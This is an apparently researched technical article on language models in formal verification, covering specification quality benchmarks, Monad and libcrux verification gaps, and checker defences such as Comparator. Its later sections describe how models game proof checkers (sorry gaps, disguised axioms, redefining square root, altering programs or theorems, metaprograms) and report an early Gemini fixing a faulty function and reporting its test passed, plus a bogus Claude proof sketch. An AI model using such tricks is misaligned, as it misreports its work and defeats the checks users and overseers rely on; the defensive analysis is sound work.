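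SpecRL uses a similar test as a reward in training. It runs a program, replaces the output with one the program would never return for that input, and measures the share of these false input-output pairs that a specification rejects. For example, suppose a method returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The false outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array. A specification that excludes empty arrays and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element rejects just the 3, so it scores 25%. If it also requires the result to be in the array, it rejects 14, 100 and 3 and scores 75%.

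Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, training a model with 7 billion parameters on this reward raised its verification rate by 49.96% and its score for rejecting false pairs by 26.46%, both in relative terms. But Huang and colleagues measure a specification against the program, not what the user intended, so a specification that perfectly describes a buggy program's behavior, including the bug, gets the highest reward.

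DafnyCert tries to prove that a specification is weak or strong instead of scoring it. To show that a specification is weak, it finds a second program that also verifies, together with an input on which the two programs disagree. To show that one is strong, it calls the same method twice on equal inputs and has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny can use only the specification in this proof, so if the proof succeeds, the specification allows only one output for each input.

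One benchmark method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its postcondition requires only that the answer be at least zero, but the benchmark had labeled the specification strong. DafnyCert found that a program that always returns 0 also verifies. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462.

DafnyCert settled 91.3% of 3,910 methods automatically, and Silva and colleagues obtained certificates for the rest with extra work. Of the 3,910 specifications, 3,323 were weak. In one benchmark, 252 of the 359 specifications labeled strong in single-method files were actually weak. The labels came from asking a language model to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem, and nobody had checked that it had.

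| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScale | Specifications that accept known wrong outputs or mishandle tested inputs | Weaknesses outside its tests and errors in the reference program |
| Spec-Harness | Which clause is too weak or too strong on the tested behavior | Weaknesses outside its tests and errors in the reference program |
| SpecRL's rejection rate | Specifications that accept outputs the program never returns | Bugs that the program and specification share |
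| DafnyCert | Proof that a specification allows one output or several | A precondition that is too narrow, or a strong specification of the wrong behavior |

DafnyCert's result also needs interpretation because some specifications should be weak. For example, a route planner may be allowed to return any of several shortest routes. A strong specification can also be wrong. Silva and colleagues found one that allowed only one output for every input, but not the output the task described.

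### Errors in half of CLEVER's specifications

LC0033 came from CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 Lean problems with human-written specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 audit the whole set. The agents wrote their own specification from each problem's description and tried to prove it equivalent to CLEVER's. If they could not, they had to explain why with an argument or a counterexample.

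The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding, including the flaw in LC0033. Four problems were impossible to solve because of other fixed parts of the benchmark. One of them would have required a proof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of numbers. Another 13 had descriptions that allowed more than one reasonable reading.

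Most of the errors, in 48 of the 80 specifications, were mistakes in writing logic in Lean, such as leaving out a pair of parentheses or writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". Some mistakes made the specification weak. One specification accepts a program that always answers "YES", and another accepts one that always returns −1. Other mistakes made the specification infeasible, for example by requiring a list to have length n even when n is negative.

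Other specifications describe the wrong behavior. One requires decryption where the problem requires encryption, and another selects the smallest prime where the problem requires the largest. A test that checks only whether a specification is too weak could miss errors like these, since the specification may still determine a single answer.

Claude exposed 34 of the 81 entries with a flawed specification or helper function by proving programs correct against them. These included 13 of the 17 entries whose errors clearly weakened the specification and 21 of the other 64. An earlier project that used property-based testing had flagged 18 of the 161 problems. Comparing two independently written specifications found far more, but took much more work by stronger models.

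This comparison has a loophole of its own. CLEVER counts specifications P and Q as equivalent if, for every program f,

(for all x, P(f, x)) ↔ (for all x, Q(f, x)).

If no program can satisfy either specification on all inputs, both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, so it holds even if the specifications have nothing else in common. Claude produced two proofs that rely on this. Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing specifications input by input, or requiring a working program for each.

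The 2026 agents proved programs correct for up to 105 of the 161 problems, while the 2025 models in the vericoding study together solved about 13. The agents had much more time and better tools, so the two results are not directly comparable. But better provers won't fix a benchmark's flawed specifications, and they can prove more programs correct against them.

The same group had earlier found errors in six of VERINA's 189 problems. That is a much lower rate than in CLEVER, though the earlier search was less thorough. If the rate is roughly right, errors in the reference material probably explain little of the drop that VeriScale measured.

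### Specifications that copy a program's bugs

Developers often want a specification for code they already have. A model asked to write one can read both the requirement and the code, but if they disagree, it may write a specification that matches the code.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with 1,403 C programs from programming contests, of which 903 were wrong. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each wrote a specification from the requirement and the program, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the specification. If the program is wrong, a faithful specification should make verification fail.

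In 2,709 attempts across the three models, Frama-C accepted 185 wrong programs. In 74 cases the specification was too weak to expose the bug. In the other 111, the researchers classified the specification as misled, meaning that it described the faulty code's behavior instead of the required behavior. GPT-5.5 had the fewest false acceptances, 33, but 27 of them had misled specifications.

There were few false acceptances, but many of the other specifications had invalid syntax or failed verification for unrelated reasons. Each model produced a specification that the researchers classified as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the results. They assigned the categories automatically, by running up to 40 tests per specification, and these labels agreed only moderately with human judgments.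 GPT-5.5's specifications were often too complex for this method to classify, so its true rate could be higher.

The results for correct programs show why a high verification rate can mislead. The rate was higher when models saw only the code (22.73%) than when they also saw the requirement (18.47%). In one example, the program calculates the number of cells in a diamond-shaped figure as 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C verified it immediately. Given the requirement as well, which builds the figure one layer at a time, the model wrote a specification that followed the layers. This specification was arguably more faithful, but Frama-C could not prove that the program's formula agreed with it.

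Copying the specification from the code is harmless if the code is right, but if the code is wrong, the copied specification can also satisfy the strength measures despite the bug. It could reject every output the program never returns, which would satisfy SpecRL, and determine a single output for every input, which would satisfy DafnyCert. Someone still has to compare the specification with the requirement.

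Wang and colleagues tried to make that comparison part of the process. In their system, a model first works out the specification from the requirement alone. It then repairs the specification after seeing the code and the verifier's errors, and a model given a separate prompt judges whether the specification is faithful enough to stop. This raised the share of wrong programs that received a faithful specification from 24.95% to 29.49%. For GPT-5.5, the share peaked after one round of repairs and then fell. Verification can fail because either the code or the specification is wrong, so further repairs can move a good specification toward the faulty code.

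## Differences between the verified model and the deployed code

A valid proof of the right specification may still be about a different program from the one people run. A hand-written model can omit important details, and it goes out of date when developers change the code. A tool can translate the source code for the proof instead, but the tool can have bugs of its own. Baxevanis said the Ethereum Foundation's agents still find bugs in verified code because of a gap between the program that was verified and the one that runs.

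### The Monad trials

The most detailed public trials of language models on this problem come from Category Labs and concern a rule about transaction fees on the Monad blockchain.

In Monad, the network's computers first agree on the order of transactions (consensus) and carry them out a few blocks later (execution). During consensus, they therefore check each transaction against account balances that are three blocks old. Suppose Alice had 50 MON, Monad's currency, three blocks ago and has since spent it all. The computers could accept her next transaction even though she can't pay the fee, and as of June 2026, the chain would halt when they tried to execute it.

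Execution reserves 10 MON in each account for fees and, with some exceptions, cancels any transaction that would spend the reserve on something else. In July 2025, Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that every transaction consensus accepts can pay its fee when it runs. The proof covered a model of the rule because developers had not yet written the code.

The company later gave several language models the flawed design documents and code from this work to see which known bugs they would find. All trials used the highest reasoning setting available at the time.

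One early design checked only the balance of the account that sent a transaction. But Bob's transaction can trigger a smart contract that Alice has allowed to spend from her account, which could empty her reserve. Category Labs found the mistake while building the Rocq model. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 missed it but found an arguably subtler mistake in the same document, in the rule for when an account may spend its reserve.

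Another design let users change the 10 MON threshold after a delay. If a user raised the threshold, there was a period in which consensus could accept a transaction that would be unable to pay its fee. Category Labs tried this bug on the most models:

| Date (2026) | Model | Task, besides reading the design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | GPT-5.2 in Codex | Prove a design in Rocq, then look for a counterexample to the original | Found the bug |
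| March | GPT-5.4 in Codex | Ordinary review | Found the bug |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Ordinary review | Missed it |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempt a Rocq proof | Found the bug |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordinary review | Missed it and reported false bugs |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Review with an old Rocq proof of a different design | Found the bug |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Ordinary review | Found the bug |

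GPT-5.2 proved its own design correct and found that the original was more permissive, but it didn't report that the original was unsafe. When Category Labs asked for a counterexample, the model found one on the first attempt.

### Finding a counterexample from the specification

The designs above were wrong before anyone wrote code. A later bug appeared only in the code, after Category Labs had proved the model correct.

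Monad runs transactions in parallel by guessing their starting balances, and it reruns a transaction if a wrong guess affects it. To save work, developers had recently relaxed this rule so that a transaction needing 1 MON doesn't rerun if the balance is 99 MON instead of 100. They wrote the reserve check at the same time in a separate branch, and its code read the guessed balance without properly recording what it assumed about that balance. This crashed one computer on the test network when a transaction couldn't pay its fee. The others kept running because the bug depended on timing. The verified model described what the reserve check should decide but left out the guessing and rerunning, so the proof about the model was still valid.

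Claude Opus 4.8 missed the bug in repeated trials when given the C++ code and the design document. The only C++ bug it reported was not real. Category Labs then gave it a formal Rocq specification of the C++ function and asked for a proof sketch, and Claude wrote a bogus one. When the company asked it in the same conversation to look for a counterexample to the specification, Claude found the bug.

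This makes sense, because a specification gives the model a definite property to break, while a model asked to review code must first work out what the code should do. Category Labs has also seen agents spend days trying to prove a false property, then find a counterexample as soon as they were asked for one. Its engineers now write the specification first, ask for counterexamples, fix what the search finds, and only then try to prove the property.

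Claude's successful attempt had a formal specification, a new instruction and an earlier failed attempt to build on, so the trial doesn't show how much each helped. Category Labs reports no trial on this bug that asked for a counterexample without the specification.

Claude also missed a bug in C++ code that hashes pairs of stored values. The code read both values by starting in one array and continuing past its end into the next. The bytes are adjacent in memory, but the C++ standard doesn't allow a program to reach them this way, and a compiler may assume it never happens. Category Labs shows the danger with a small test program. GCC 15 compiled it without a warning, and it returned 123 when the value in memory was 0.

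Engineers found the hashing bug while trying to prove that the C++ code matched a verified model. Claude missed the bug even when they asked it to look for this general kind of error, though it found a different bug in a function that nobody had verified.

Category Labs says its sample is too small for definite conclusions. It also doesn't know whether newer models were trained on its earlier proofs or conversations. Such training could explain why Opus 4.8 found the threshold bug that Opus 4.6 had missed in review, but it can't explain the failures. The company had never discussed the parallel-execution bug or the hashing bug with Anthropic's models.

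The company also has an interest in the result. It plans to verify the whole Monad execution client and used the same post to recruit engineers for the work. It chose bugs it already knew about, several of them from its own proofs, so the trials can't show how many bugs review catches but verification misses. A crash revealed the parallel-execution bug. The company argues that a proof about the C++ code would have caught it, which is plausible, but it made that judgment after the bug was known.

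### Thirteen vulnerabilities around verified cryptography

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes similar gaps in cryptographic software, apparently found without language models. It reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from Cryspen, a company that some versions of the work call CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code and four in verified specifications or proofs. The abstract mentions no language model, and Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, wrote in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) that finding three of those four took "one fork and a careful read". This doesn't rule out help from a model, but the work is best treated as a human-led comparison for the model attacks.

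Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types, which Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarizes. The examples below seem to fit these types, though Kobeissi may classify some differently.

| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A processor instruction behaves differently from its model | An unverified substitute for a missing ARM instruction corrupted hashes |
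| Code that calls a verified function omits a check or mishandles an error | hpke-rs accepted an all-zero shared secret, which makes the resulting keys predictable |
| A specification leaves out a rule that users need | libcrux accepted two forms of the same ECDSA signature |
| Code that joins verified parts contains a mistake | Ed25519 key generation fixed certain bits before hashing the seed, which removed some of its randomness |
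| The specification or proof is wrong | ML-KEM decompression used the wrong constant |

The ARM bug came to light in November 2025, when Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys from the same seed on different machines, according to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026). Another bug, in how libcrux ordered bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal.

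The post also describes a message counter in hpke-rs that could hold only about 4.3 billion values. A debug build would crash when the counter overflowed, but in the version people use, the counter would return to zero and reuse values that must never repeat. An attacker could then recover the contents of messages.

The flaws in specifications are different because the running code could be correct. ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that should resist quantum computers, compresses numbers to d bits. To decompress a number x, a program calculates 3329x / 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest integer. Since integer division rounds down, the program first adds half the divisor:

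⌊(3329x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead, the constant that belongs in the compression formula. For d = 4 and x = 1, the specification gives 312, but the correct answer is 208. The Rust code uses the right formula. Symbolic Software says that the two formulas disagree on every input for the five values of d it lists, but both give 0 when d = 11 and x = 0.

The specification of ML-KEM encryption also left out a conversion, so it added polynomials in two incompatible representations. Again, the Rust code was right. A lemma in the proof claimed that 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4095, fit in a single bit. The remaining flaw was in ML-DSA, a digital signature standard, where a specification for one kind of processor multiplied a number by itself instead of by a second number.

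Checking the proofs should have exposed at least the ML-KEM flaws, since correct code can't match a wrong specification. But Symbolic Software found that the build admitted the relevant modules, so F* accepted their proofs without checking them. The false lemma went unchecked because a default setting skipped slow proofs, and Symbolic Software found nothing in the repository that turned the setting off. Cryspen's documentation still listed the lemma's module as fully verified.

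### Cryspen's reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, responded on February 12, 2026, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, after Symbolic Software had reported its first findings but before it published the specification errors. Bhargavan (2026) conceded that libcrux contained unverified code and acknowledged two recent bugs in it, including the ARM bug, which Bhargavan had introduced. Bhargavan also said that users must trust the translator, F* and the Rust compiler. In an older library, HACL*, the developers had twice found errors in the specifications. Bhargavan nevertheless maintained that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

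Symbolic Software answered the same day with the two wrong ML-KEM specifications and the false lemma. Whether these refute Bhargavan's claim depends on what "verified code" means. None of the three made the Rust code produce a wrong result, so the claim could still be true of the running program. But they undermine the claim that Cryspen had verified that code against the standard, because two specifications differed from the standard and some of the proofs were unchecked.

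They also conflict with another statement in the reply, that every change to the repository must "reverify all the code" before Cryspen accepts it. If the build skipped slow proofs by default, Cryspen was not reverifying all the code.

Tests provide some evidence that the running code is sound. *cross checking post quantum kem part 3* describes 77.7 million comparisons between the ML-KEM code in libcrux and two other libraries, in which the results always matched. However, the tests ran only about 60% of the lines in libcrux's ML-KEM files and could not reveal an error in a formal specification.

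Cryspen fixed bugs that Symbolic Software reported. Cryspen's February advisory, reproduced by GCVE (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of them, and in March the company fixed two more in the ML-DSA verifier. The dispute was partly about disclosure. Symbolic Software says Cryspen blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes before adopting them. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, Bhargavan later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories". Symbolic Software performs cryptographic audits, so both companies have a commercial interest in how people judge verified cryptography.

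### Gaps in the hax translator

Cryspen verifies much of libcrux with hax, a tool that translates Rust into the languages of several proof systems, including F*. Kobeissi's second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), examines whether the F* version means the same as the Rust program. It identifies three classes of gap: translation steps that distort the program's meaning, operations that F* accepts without a description of what they compute, and annotations that add unproven facts.

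Kobeissi wrote five small cryptographic programs to demonstrate the gaps. They show what hax can let through, not that libcrux contains the same mistakes. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) gives the results of checking them in F*:

| Class of gap | What the examples contain | Full F* check |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted translation | Two loops whose bodies F* can't use in a proof | Failed, reportedly for an unrelated reason |
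| Distorted translation | Arithmetic that can overflow without a crash | Passed |
| Operation without a description | Bit rotation in the cipher ChaCha20 | Passed |
| Unproven fact | A false assumption about a secret key | Passed |

The loop problem affects a security check in ML-DSA. To sign a message, a program generates candidate signatures until one falls within a bound, because publishing one outside it could reveal the secret key. To reason about a loop, F* needs a quantity that gets smaller on every pass. If the programmer doesn't supply one, hax uses 0, which never gets smaller, so F* can't prove anything about what the loop does.

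A full check may still alert the developer. In a Lean tutorial on the same page as Cryspen's *hax 0.4* (2026), the default leads to the same impossible requirement, and the user sees an error until they supply a better quantity. The danger is greater if a project skips the check. Symbolic Software says projects using hax do this in practice for modules with such loops. Its post also describes a loop that a better quantity wouldn't fix, because the F* library doesn't define the operation that hax uses to represent the loop.

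In the overflow example, the translation treats an overflow as a crash, as a debug build does. In a release build, an unverified caller that breaks the precondition can get a wrong number instead of a crash.

The false assumption is more serious because it can make any later statement in the function provable. The annotation has no effect when the Rust program runs, but it becomes an axiom in F*. Kobeissi's example sets one bit of a key to 1 and then immediately assumes that the bit is 0, which creates a contradiction.

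The rotation example is weaker than it appears, because the incomplete description of rotation mainly prevents useful proofs about the cipher. The description given to F* includes only that a rotation returns a 32-bit number. A program that rotates by the wrong amount would therefore pass a check for crashes, but F* could not prove that it met a specification naming the correct amount.

Translation can also happen after verification. According to *cross checking post quantum kem part 2*, a further chain of tools translates the verified Rust into the C version of libcrux used in Signal, so users have to trust those tools too.

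### Proving and testing the deployed code

The most direct defense is to verify the code that people will run. Category Labs now does this for parts of Monad's C++ code. One tool copies the structure of the C++ program into Rocq, and a separate set of rules defines what each construct means. Category Labs prefers this to converting C++ into a functional program, the way hax converts Rust, because a simpler translation is easier to trust. This approach exposed the hashing bug and should rule out errors like the one in parallel execution.

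The fee proof assumes seven properties of Monad's core execution without proving them. Category Labs has not verified the consensus side of the check, which is written in Rust. Its proof that parallel execution gives the same result as running transactions in order covers a simplified program and leaves out changes since February 2025.

Proof agents can also find bugs in the code they are trying to verify. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a hash function that put some output bytes in the wrong place if an earlier request had stopped partway through a 64-bit block. Programs that requested all the output at once never triggered the bug, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA request it in pieces. The agent couldn't complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line fix.

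Such proofs are getting much cheaper. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), the AI system CryptoProver wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a widely used Rust library in 11.4 hours for $466.99, without changing the executable code. The original developers had reported five months of work by three people. People supplied the specifications for the library's public functions, and CryptoProver's proofs don't rule out timing leaks.

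As proofs become easier to produce, the translator matters more. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes a pipeline that translates Rust into Lean with hax or Aeneas, then uses AI systems to write the proofs. If the translation is wrong, the proofs are about a different program from the Rust code, and a better prover won't fix that.

Symbolic Software argued that hax had to translate from a later stage of compilation, as Aeneas does, to fully handle Rust's references and automatic cleanup code. Cryspen has since built hax's new Lean translation on Aeneas, but the F* translation still uses the old engine. Cryspen also tests its models of Rust's core library for accuracy.

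Verification can also avoid translation from a high-level language. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* describes a proof about assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor runs. The proof also covers protection against timing attacks, which CryptoProver's proof does not.

When a full proof would take too much work, developers can run the model and the code side by side. Category Labs did this for staking, in which users lock up MON to earn rewards. A fuzzer generated sequences of operations and, after every step, compared the model's results with the code's and checked that the staking account held exactly as much MON as it owed.

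The engineers then deliberately added bugs to the code to test whether the fuzzer would find them. It missed one because it never created more than 256 validators, the participants who help run the network. After the engineers made it occasionally create 260, it quickly found the bug. A test like this can catch differences that a proof about the model would miss, but only in situations the fuzzer reaches. To catch the bug in parallel execution, for example, the fuzzer would probably also have to vary the timing.

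Unverified code needs tests based on the standard. Symbolic Software's *Crucible* links each test for ML-KEM and ML-DSA to a section of the standard and a type of bug. The company ran it on 15 implementations, including libcrux. Such tests are better suited to finding the checks omitted from the ML-DSA verifier than more proofs about the mathematical code it calls.

### Rerunning proofs and publishing the boundary

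A simpler defense against the false lemma in libcrux was to run the existing proof. Red Sky Alliance reports that Amazon Web Services checks the proofs for its own cryptographic library whenever the code changes. Kobeissi found the same five types of failure there, but found them better managed. *Verification Theatre* recommends, among other measures, marking slow proofs as unfinished instead of silently skipping them, and making proof tools fail when run in a mode that doesn't check anything.

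Projects also need to keep translations current. With hax 0.4, a project can translate its Rust code again after each change and compare the result with the stored translation. If the two differ, the stored translation and any proof based on it may describe old code.

Neither step helps with code that no proof covers, such as the wrappers in libcrux. Both bugs found in lean-zip were also outside its proofs, according to jmason.ie (2026). For such code, Kobeissi recommends publishing a machine-readable list of the modules, properties and platforms that a project has verified. Amazon already keeps such records and states that its proofs cover only parts of its library. Such a list shows both reviewers and attacking agents where to look for bugs.

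The list also has to match what the build checks. For the libcrux module with the false lemma, even the source file's header contradicted the documentation, describing the check as only partial. Kobeissi's audit method therefore compares public claims with the build settings, and the formal specification with the published standard. Both comparisons need only a text editor and ordinary command-line tools.

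## Proof files that pass without proving the intended statement

The flaws so far have been in what people gave the checker, such as a wrong specification or an inaccurate model of the code. A language model that writes the proof can add flaws of its own by returning a file that the checker accepts but that doesn't prove the statement the model was given, even if the kernel has no bugs.

### How a bad file gets through

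Proof assistants let people leave gaps in a proof and fill them in later. In Lean, the placeholder `sorry` can stand in for the proof of any statement. A file with gaps still builds, with only a warning, so a script that checks only whether the build succeeded will count the theorem as proved. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark made from gaps in real Lean projects, therefore requires a model's answer to reduce the number of gaps by exactly one and leave the goals of the others unchanged.

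A model can also declare the fact it needs as an axiom. A checker can't reject every axiom, because legitimate projects use them too. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on a set of online Lean tools from the company Axiom, shows that an axiom can be hard to spot. It gives an example of a file that compiles even though it proves that 1 = 2. The file defines a new command that has a reassuring name but declares a false axiom, and a custom tactic uses that axiom in the proof.

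A model that can edit the whole file may also pass the check by weakening or deleting the theorem statement. Or it can leave the statement's text alone and change a definition that the theorem uses. Another *AXLE* example redefines the square root as a function that returns its input. √4 = 4 then becomes provable, and a reader would probably assume that the theorem was about the usual square root.

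If the theorem is about a program, the model can change the program. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) gives an example in which a model only had to add a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass through a loop. The model also changed the loop's starting value from a + 1 to a, so any proof of the modified code is about a different program from the original.

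Metaprograms are the hardest to deal with. Mathematicians use them to define their own notation and tactics, but metaprograms can also change how Lean interprets the word "theorem", add a statement to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel, or even alter other files on the computer. A reader therefore can't reliably tell from the text of a file containing metaprograms what Lean has checked.

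### What models have done

In the vericoding benchmark, models fill in only the marked blocks of a template, and a script searches those blocks for cheating before accepting a solution.

Bursuc and colleagues looked for four patterns. Some blocks contained a gap or assumed something false, which turns off the proof check. In others, the model tried to replace the postcondition with "true", which the researchers prevent by not letting models alter the specification. A program could also copy an implementation from the specification. The researchers partly block this in Dafny and Verus by using proof-only functions, which running code can't call. They regard some copying as inevitable and leave it to specification writers to reveal less of the implementation.

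The researchers anticipated one remaining pattern that no model used, which was to open a comment in one block and close it in a later one so that the checker would ignore the specification in between. They also read a sample of the successful solutions themselves and found no cheating that the script had missed, but the sample was small and could have missed something rare.

The food delivery company Meituan needed similar filters to train a prover with 560 billion parameters. Its paper, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), describes proofs that changed the theorem's conditions or contained axioms invented by the model. The filter converts the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and rejects the proof if its theorem doesn't match the original.

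Filters that read only a proof's text can miss a gap in it. Vamshi and Yang found this when testing their own search method in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (August 2026). The search builds proof plans in ordinary language. In each of four rounds, it picks a partial plan, and a model proposes four next steps. A model then scores each step from 0 to 1 and writes several complete Lean proofs from it. The step's total is this score plus the share of those proofs that compile without a visible gap, so it can reach 2 points.

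To choose where to continue, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + √(2 ln N / n),

where Q is the branch's average score, n is the number of visits to it and N is the number of visits to its parent. The second term favors branches that the search has rarely tried. A false proof that compiles raises Q, which makes the search more likely to return to the branch that produced it. With a budget of 32 proofs per theorem, each step gets two proofs, so one false success adds 0.5 to that step's score.

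Vamshi and Yang then had Lean list the axioms behind every proof that had compiled. Lean treats a gap as an axiom, so a hidden gap shows up in the list. They audited three provers on four benchmarks and found false proofs only from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of 659 competition problems.

| Method | Proofs tried per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit | Removed |
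|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 11 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 19 |

Increasing the number of independent attempts from 32 to 128 seemed to solve five more problems, but the audit reduced that gain to one. The search produced more false proofs than independent attempts did, though Vamshi and Yang don't attribute this to the search. At 128 attempts, the audit removed a similar share of both methods' solutions (43% for the search and 44% for independent attempts), so the search may have produced more false proofs only because it produced more proofs overall. These figures come from a single run.

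The gaps came from a known flaw in a Lean tactic that looks for useful lemmas. Under certain conditions, the tactic reported success without the usual warning about a gap. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), the flaw was present in Lean versions before 4.20.0 and affected at least three proofs that DeepSeek had claimed for its provers. Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, so an update would probably have stopped these proofs from passing. The audit is still worth running on newer versions, because it doesn't depend on knowing which tactic is faulty.

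### The dispute over adversarial robustness

In January 2026, several formal-methods researchers argued that interactive theorem proving, the use of proof assistants such as Lean, is not adversarially robust, meaning that it can fail when someone writing a proof is trying to get around the check. People who review a coworker's proof can usually assume that the coworker is honest, but the researchers argued that reviewers shouldn't assume this about a model that tends to reward hack.

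The researchers gave ACL2 as one example, a proof assistant that lets users mark code as trusted. A file with this mark can redefine "plus" and then prove that 1 + 1 = 3. An expert would be suspicious of a marked file, but someone who only wants to know whether the proof passed might not be. The researchers saw a similar risk in Lean's metaprograms and pointed out that proof assistants also have soundness bugs.

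The researchers had also seen a model replace the program it was meant to test. When they asked an early version of Gemini to test a deliberately faulty sorting function, it corrected the function while writing the test, ran the test on the corrected version and reported that the test passed.

They also warned, less convincingly, that a model might use the axiom of choice when the user wanted a working algorithm. This axiom lets a proof refer to an object without saying how to compute it. But Lean won't compile a function whose result depends on the axiom, and using it only in the proof doesn't affect the running program.

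A commenter agreed that Lean wasn't robust but said this was because too little effort had gone into the tools. The commenter thought that Lean was much closer to robust than other kinds of systems and that its kernel had no known holes. The obvious problem, in the commenter's view, was that a file could run arbitrary code while Lean was building it, which developers could fix. In the meantime, the commenter wrote important theorem statements with as little AI help as possible and searched AI-written files for metaprograms that change how Lean reads them, but had found none so far.

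The reply has held up well on metaprograms but less well on the kernel. Lean's developers now have a tool that keeps metaprograms away from the final check, while models have since found soundness bugs in the kernel.

### Checking a Lean proof from an untrusted source

A first precaution is to freeze the specification, by blocking edits to it or comparing it with a saved copy after every attempt. This stops a model from replacing a postcondition with "true". It wouldn't stop the square root trick if the model could still change definitions elsewhere in the file.

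The Lean Language Reference describes further checks. The first is the mark that the editor shows beside a proved theorem. It means that the kernel accepted a proof of that theorem, but a lemma the proof relies on may still have a gap. Listing the axioms that the theorem depends on also checks its lemmas. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard axioms, so a gap or an invented axiom is easy to see in the list. A calculation that the kernel accepted from compiled code without checking also appears there, because Lean records an axiom for it.

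This check would expose the disguised axiom in *AXLE*, regardless of what the file named the command that created it. But the list doesn't show whether the theorem is the intended one. It also comes from the same Lean session that processed the file, so a malicious metaprogram could interfere with it. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* adds that benchmark designers should forbid axioms in the problem files and in everything those files import, since a model could exploit any axiom already there.

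Another tool, lean4checker, uses the kernel to recheck the proofs that Lean stored during the build. This catches theorems that a metaprogram added without a check. But by then the build has already run the metaprogram, which could have tampered with the computer. The tool also assumes that the stored files are validly formatted, so an attacker could try to exploit it with a malformed file.

None of these checks compares the theorem with the one the user asked for. The script SafeVerify does, according to its page in Reservoir, Lean's package registry. The user supplies a reference file with the theorem and a gap for the proof. SafeVerify checks that the submitted theorem matches the reference after Lean has translated both into its core language, where the false square root and the real one have different names. It also rechecks the proof and its axioms.

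Axiom offers a faster comparison, but it relies on the Lean session behaving correctly. Axiom warns on its *verify_proof* page that "a sufficiently creative adversary" could use metaprograms to make an invalid proof look valid. The company doesn't expect to fix this and recommends slower tools for untrusted proofs.

### How Comparator works

Lean's own tool for this is Comparator. In October 2025, its developer, Henrik Böving, described it on Lean Zulip (2025), the Lean community's discussion forum, as similar to SafeVerify. The Lean team originally built it to judge proofs by language models in a series of mathematics competitions. It needs a trusted file with the theorem, called the challenge, and an untrusted file with the same theorem and a proof, called the solution. Reservoir's *Comparator* page describes what happens next:

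1. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox, which restricts what the code in a file can change on the computer.
2. It exports the result as plain data, also in a sandbox.
3. It builds and exports the solution in the same way. Any metaprograms in the solution run here.
4. It checks that the theorem is the same in both exports, along with every definition that the theorem uses, directly or indirectly.
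5. It checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list.
6. It sends the exported proof through the kernel again, and through other kernels if the user has asked for this.

The export keeps metaprograms out of the last three steps because the exported file contains definitions and proofs but no code that Lean would run. A metaprogram can affect what goes into the export but not how Comparator checks it. If it exports a different theorem, step 4 fails, and if it exports an invalid proof, step 6 should fail. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files, because Lean copies them straight into memory and an attacker could exploit this with a carefully corrupted file.

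The user still has to trust the sandbox, Comparator itself and at least one of the kernels. The challenge and everything it imports must also be correct. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, because its metaprograms could have changed the challenge. Opening the solution in an editor that runs Lean carries the same risk, so a reviewer should run Comparator first.

A proof can also pass without settling the intended question when the model has to supply a definition as well as a proof. Suppose a challenge asks whether a conjecture is true, and the model must define an answer and prove it equivalent to the conjecture. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a model could define the answer as the conjecture itself, which makes the proof trivial. Reservoir therefore says that a person or another program must always check such definitions.

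Vericoding tasks have this form, since the model writes the program. Comparator would check that the program has the right name and type and that the theorem about it holds. For task LC0033, it would accept the function that always returns an empty list, because that function meets the specification.

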